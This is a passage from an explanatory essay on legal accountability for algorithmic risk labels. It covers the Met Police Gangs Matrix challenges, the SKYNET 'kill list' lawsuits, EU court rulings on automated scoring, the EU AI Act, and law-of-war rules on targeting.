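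The Metropolitan Police published the threshold for listing someone. Officers had to identify the person as a gang member and corroborate this with reliable intelligence from more than one source. A gang meant a fairly durable, mainly street-based group of young people who saw themselves as a group, were seen as one by others, and engaged in crime and violence. Software then gave each person a "harm score" based on arrests, convictions and intelligence about violence or weapons. The score determined a rating of red, amber or green (the lowest risk). The police declined to explain the formula to Computer Weekly, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone had tested it against later events.

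Amnesty International found that 40% of the people on the Matrix had a harm score of zero, meaning that the police had no record of their involvement in a violent offence. Fewer than 5% were rated red, and 75% had been victims of violence. The police's own operating model required people to meet the definition and reach a set score, so the many zero scores suggest that officers were listing people by association.

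The two-source rule was weaker than it looks. An Amnesty researcher told Computer Weekly that police reports could count as corroboration, and that someone could be named in a report for being in a car that officers stopped. Suppose one officer records four friends in a car, and another finds a photograph of the same four online. The file now has two sources, but both show only that the four know each other. The police also tracked certain crimes as proxies for gang activity, including knife crime among under-25s that was unrelated to domestic violence, but figures from the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) suggested that gangs accounted for only a small share of serious youth violence.

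In 2018, 78% of the people on the Gangs Matrix were black. That figure alone doesn't show that the labels were wrong, because rates of gang violence might have differed between groups. But MOPAC's own review that year found the share of young black men on the Matrix "disproportionate to their likelihood of criminality and victimisation", as quoted in OnLondon's *Metropolitan Police recommended to ‘comprehensively overhaul’ its Gangs Matrix database*. The review also called a gangs matrix a necessary tool for reducing violent crime.

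### What the regulator and the lawsuit changed

Outsiders first saw the list when somebody leaked the Haringey borough copy to the campaigner Stafford Scott, who told Amnesty. Amnesty raised concerns with the ICO, which began investigating in October 2017 and issued a 27-page enforcement notice in November 2018. People on the list had often learned of it by accident, for example when an employer turned them down or a council threatened to evict them.

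The ICO accepted that a database for tackling violent gang crime had a valid purpose. But according to the ICO's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*, the Matrix did not properly distinguish victims from offenders, and the police shared it too widely. They gave data to organisations including schools, housing associations and jobcentres, sometimes without any agreement on how it could be used. They had no formal process for telling people they were listed or for letting them object. Some boroughs also kept informal lists of people who had been removed, according to SCL's *Met Police’s use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998* (2018), so correcting the official list did not necessarily end the monitoring.

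The notice gave the police six months to comply. They had to assess the effects on privacy, review all their data sharing and report to the ICO every month. They removed 374 people from the list, according to BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*, and in February 2020 the ICO was satisfied with the changes, as MOPAC (2021) recorded. But the share of black people on the list did not fall, and people who suspected they were on it still had trouble finding out.

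Awate Suleiman, a musician whom police had repeatedly arrested for offences he had not committed, asked for more than 30 months whether he was on the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix. He found out that he wasn't on it only after he began legal proceedings, according to Liberty's *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022). Liberty, a human rights group, brought the case in February 2022 for Suleiman and UNJUST UK, an organisation that challenges injustice in the criminal justice system. They argued that the Matrix discriminated against black people, who by then made up 80% of those listed.

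The police settled in November 2022, days before the hearing. They conceded that the Matrix had operated unlawfully and had breached the right to private and family life. They also agreed that, if people asked, they would tell them whether they were listed, who had received their data and what that data contained. They could refuse only for limited reasons, which the ICO could review. By then they had removed more than 1,100 people, nearly two-thirds of the list, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*.

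The police made this concession less than three years after satisfying the regulator, the ICO. The ICO had focused mainly on how they stored, secured and shared the data, and an agency can handle a label carefully even if the label is wrong. The lawsuit also challenged the basis for listing people. But the police gave way before a judge could rule, as happened with the British visa streaming tool, so no judgment explains which reasons for listing someone were acceptable.

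The police stopped using the Matrix on 13 February 2024. They kept the data for another year, solely to answer requests from people who wanted to see their records, and planned to destroy it on 13 February 2025. Deletion protects people from further use of a bad label, but it also removes the evidence. Liberty had warned that hundreds of people might never know they had been listed, and after deletion they could no longer find out from the police. A school or landlord that had received a copy might still have it. An MP asked the government what deletion would mean for access to justice. In a written answer titled *Gangs*, justice minister Sackman (2025) pointed to the extra 12 months and to the police's operational independence.

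The police maintained that the Matrix saved lives. Among 7,000 people who had been on it, convictions, cautions and warnings rose before those people were listed, fell sharply while they were on it and fell more gradually after they left. But officers tend to list people whose recent record is at its worst, and such records often improve anyway. Suleiman said that MOPAC's researchers claimed to have allowed for people growing older and calmer. A stronger test would compare the people on the Matrix with people who had similar records but were never listed.

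The Violence Harm Assessment, which replaced the Matrix, fixes some of its faults. According to Ffrench and Whitfield, two critics of the Matrix, the new system scores people on offences, limits how long they stay listed, and is not shared with partner agencies. They also report that 67% of the people listed in the new system are black and that the police could not explain why. Scoring offences means people are no longer listed because of who their friends are, but offence records still depend partly on where officers look.

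### Two journalists and the American "kill list"

In March 2017 two journalists, Ahmad Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued the US government over a label they could not prove it had given them. SKYNET had ranked Zaidan's phone highly. Kareem, an American who interviewed rebels in Syria, had narrowly escaped five air strikes in the summer of 2016. In *Zaidan et al v. Trump et al*, Zaidan and Kareem (2017) alleged that US algorithms had used their travel, contacts and social media to put them on a list of people to be killed. They asked the court to bar the government from listing them unless it gave them notice, access to the evidence and a hearing.

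Their complaint gave an innocent explanation for each possible cue. Zaidan talked to militants because he interviewed them, and his Twitter feed contained words such as "Taliban" and "martyr" because he reported on militants. But no released document shows that his tweets affected any score, and the SKYNET slides describe phone records.

An American federal court can hear a case only if the person bringing it has standing, which means showing an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. In June 2018, in *Zaidan v. Trump*, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided that Zaidan had no standing. She rejected the government's argument that he could not rely on a leaked classified document at all, but she found nothing to connect SKYNET's list of potential terrorists to a list of people to be killed. Zaidan had not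 named anyone on the first list whom the United States had then attacked.

Kareem's case could continue because the judge found it plausible that the United States had targeted him. But she dismissed his claims that officials had listed him arbitrarily, without legal authority or against the law, because she considered these political questions outside a court's role. His constitutional claims survived, including the claim that he should have had notice and a chance to respond. At best, he could have won a fairer procedure, not a ruling that the label was wrong.

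Two months of settlement talks followed. According to a footnote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Zaidan et al v. Trump et al* (2019), the government agreed to read a written submission from Kareem and take it into account if officials had decided or were considering whether to target him. Kareem declined and asked to see the government's information first so that he could rebut it. Without that information, he would have had to guess which of his contacts or journeys needed explaining. But a submission might at least have put his account before someone who could change the entry.

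The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold information from a court if disclosure could reasonably be expected to endanger national security. Officials argued that a man who learned he was a target could change his habits to escape, and that an answer either way could expose intelligence sources. Judge Collyer read classified statements from the acting defense secretary and the director of national intelligence, and agreed. She called Kareem's need for the information "unquestionably strong", but the privilege is absolute once a court accepts it. In a criminal trial, the government must disclose evidence that matters to the defence or drop the charge. Kareem had brought a civil suit, so he had no such protection, and the judge dismissed his case in September 2019.

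The D.C. Circuit's *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021) ended the case on different grounds. It held that Kareem, too, lacked standing, because his complaint did not plausibly show that the United States had launched any of the five strikes or that any had targeted him. Syrian and Russian aircraft were bombing the same areas, and Kareem's lawyer conceded that nobody could be certain one of the weapons was an American-type Hellfire missile. The judges thought forces on the Syrian government's side were a more likely explanation. They vacated the ruling on state secrets without deciding whether it was correct. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2021 without giving a reason, according to Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit*.

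The appeals judges worried that otherwise anyone who used a phone, met militants and lived near explosions could sue. Their concern about base rates is reasonable, since near misses were common in Aleppo in 2016. But their reasoning leaves a person scored in secret with almost no way to begin a challenge, because the person needs evidence to get into court and the best evidence of the label is in the government's files. Even if the person gets into court, the government can invoke the privilege. No court established whether either journalist was on a list, so the case isn't evidence for or against the labels' accuracy.

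A label that causes visible and repeated harm is easier to challenge. In *Jibril v. Mayorkas* (2021), the D.C. Circuit gave standing to a family who believed they were on a terrorist watchlist, had gone through intrusive airport searches, and planned to travel again soon. But standing did not win them the case, and the Supreme Court later refused to review it (MLFA, *U.S. Supreme Court refuses to review case of family who was searched*). The government has also used the state secrets privilege in watchlist cases (Congressional Research Service, *The State Secrets Privilege*).

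### Three European rulings on scores and reasons

Europeans can ask for more, at least when a label comes from a civilian agency or a company. Three judgments by the Court of Justice of the European Union deal with different parts of the problem.

The first, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), concerned an EU law that requires airlines to send booking records to national authorities. The authorities compare the records with databases and with criteria fixed in advance, such as an unusual route. The records include payment details, so paying in cash could be one of these criteria. A Belgian human rights group challenged the law. The court upheld it but interpreted it narrowly. The criteria must not discriminate, and they must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt. Staff must check every match individually. The court had reason to insist on this check, since staff had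 rejected at least five out of six automated matches in 2018 and 2019.

The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human review. It reasoned that nobody might be able to explain why such a program had flagged a passenger, which would make the result hard to challenge in court. This restriction does not clearly cover training labels. A developer could train a model once on officers' past suspicions, extract fixed criteria from it and have an official approve them. It is unclear whether that would satisfy the judgment, but the ban on discriminatory criteria would still apply.

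In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender had refused a German woman a loan after a credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency would not disclose how it had weighted her data, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, the agency could deny making any decision, while the lender could say it did not know how the score worked. The same problem can arise when one office rates visa applicants and another refuses them.

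In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court ruled on what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of how the company had used her data to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claimed that the explanation contained trade secrets, it had to show the material to a regulator or court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

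At the invented airport, an explanation of this kind might tell a traveller that paying by card would have cut their score from 10% to 1%. The traveller would learn which cue mattered, but not that the training label was an analyst's suspicion rather than a proven case of smuggling. To find that out, they would have to ask what the score predicts and who supplied the labels.

The last two judgments interpret the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which applies to companies and to most visa offices but not to police investigations. A separate directive covers the police and also restricts fully automated decisions, but its right of access does not expressly include the logic behind them. Neither law governs national security work, so a European equivalent of SKYNET would probably fall outside both.

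### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act is the law that deals most directly with training labels. It bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk.

Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, and it generally does not cover programs that predict where crimes will happen, such as PredPol. The Act also bans using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or political opinions, and it bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as searching for missing people.

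The Act classes most of the policing and border tools it covers as high-risk rather than banning them. These include software that assesses a person's risk of offending based on more than a profile, tools that assess whether a traveller poses a security or migration risk, and tools that help officials examine visa and asylum applications. Lie detectors such as iBorderCtrl are also high-risk. The ban on software that reads emotions covers only workplaces and schools.

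The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document how they labelled and cleaned their training data, examine the data for bias, and state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". For the checkpoint classifier, a developer would have to write that "courier" means "a rider whom one analyst suspected because he turned back". A regulator who read that would see the fault. But the Act does not give the rider a right to read the documentation, and police and migration systems are listed in a restricted section of the register that the public cannot see.

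These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the policing and migration uses described here. The original Act gave the EU's large border databases, including ETIAS, until the end of 2030 to comply. A person refused entry in the meantime will have to rely on data protection and discrimination law.

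The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. It therefore does not cover the training data for a purely military classifier, even if the labels closely resemble those in a police file. The Act would cover the same software if a police force used it for ordinary investigations.

### Doubt and verification in the law of war

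The main written rules for armed conflict are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but many of its rules bind them as customary law. Three of its rules are relevant to labels.

The first is the presumption that a person of doubtful status is a civilian. States disagree about how much doubt triggers it. Britain has said that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The US military's legal manual did not recognise such a presumption until its 2023 revision.

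A classifier can hide the doubt on which the presumption of civilian status depends. Suppose annotators are 60% sure that each of 1,000 similar men is a fighter. If they have to choose one answer, they will label all 1,000 as fighters, and the trained model will give similar men a score close to 100%. An officer who sees that score has little reason to hesitate. Yet even if the annotators' 60% estimate was accurate, about 400 of the 1,000 men were civilians. The presumption applies when the officer decides whether to attack, and it does not expressly require annotators to label a doubtful man as a civilian, or even as "cannot tell".

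The second rule requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. An annotator who labelled video three years earlier is not planning an attack, so the duty does not obviously apply to the labelling. But the labels can affect whether a commander has met the duty. A commander who knows that a model was trained on unverified suspicions can hardly claim to have done everything feasible by relying on its score alone. The commander may not know this, though, and lawyers generally judge such decisions by the information reasonably available at the time. The outcome may then depend on whether lawyers count only what the commander knew or what the whole armed force knew, as with the analyst's unread note about the school in Minab.

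The third rule, in Article 36 of the protocol, requires states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This rule is best suited to examining training data because the review takes place before anyone uses the weapon. A reviewer could ask for the labelling guide, the reference outcomes and the share of doubtful cases. But the article does not mention data, and few states publish their reviews. States may also decide that software which only recommends targets is none of these and so needs no review. It is also not settled how much retraining on new labels makes a system new enough to review again.

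The United States and Russia are among the states that consider existing law sufficient. On this view, the rules apply to any technology, and the lawfulness of an attack does not depend on whether a mistake came from a spy, a map or a model. Commanders remain responsible for checking, and a label does no harm until someone acts on it. Another argument for this view is that detailed rules about today's training methods could soon be out of date.

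Critics reply that dividing the work leaves no one responsible. The annotator never chose a target, the developer never saw the battlefield, and the commander reasonably trusted a system that the military had approved. Each may have acted lawfully even though the label was wrong from the start. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has called for new binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

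The existing duties seem broad enough to condemn an attack based on a bad label, provided that somebody can obtain the records. They are weakest on access to those records. None of the three rules gives the person labelled, or the family of someone killed, a right to see the label, and the duty to verify does not require an army to keep a record of who made the label.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

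States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. They gave a group of government experts until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to draft elements of an agreement. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a result. The UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none was in force in early December.

Even a treaty based on the group's drafts might not cover many of the labels that matter. The drafts describe an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. The officers said that a person approved each target Lavender suggested, however brief the review, so software like it would probably not count as an autonomous weapon.

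A non-binding declaration that the United States launched in 2023, and that dozens of other states have endorsed, addresses training data more directly. It states that military AI should have data sources and documentation that the relevant defence personnel can audit. Those personnel work for the armed forces whose labels they would be checking, and the declaration gives outsiders no right to see the results.
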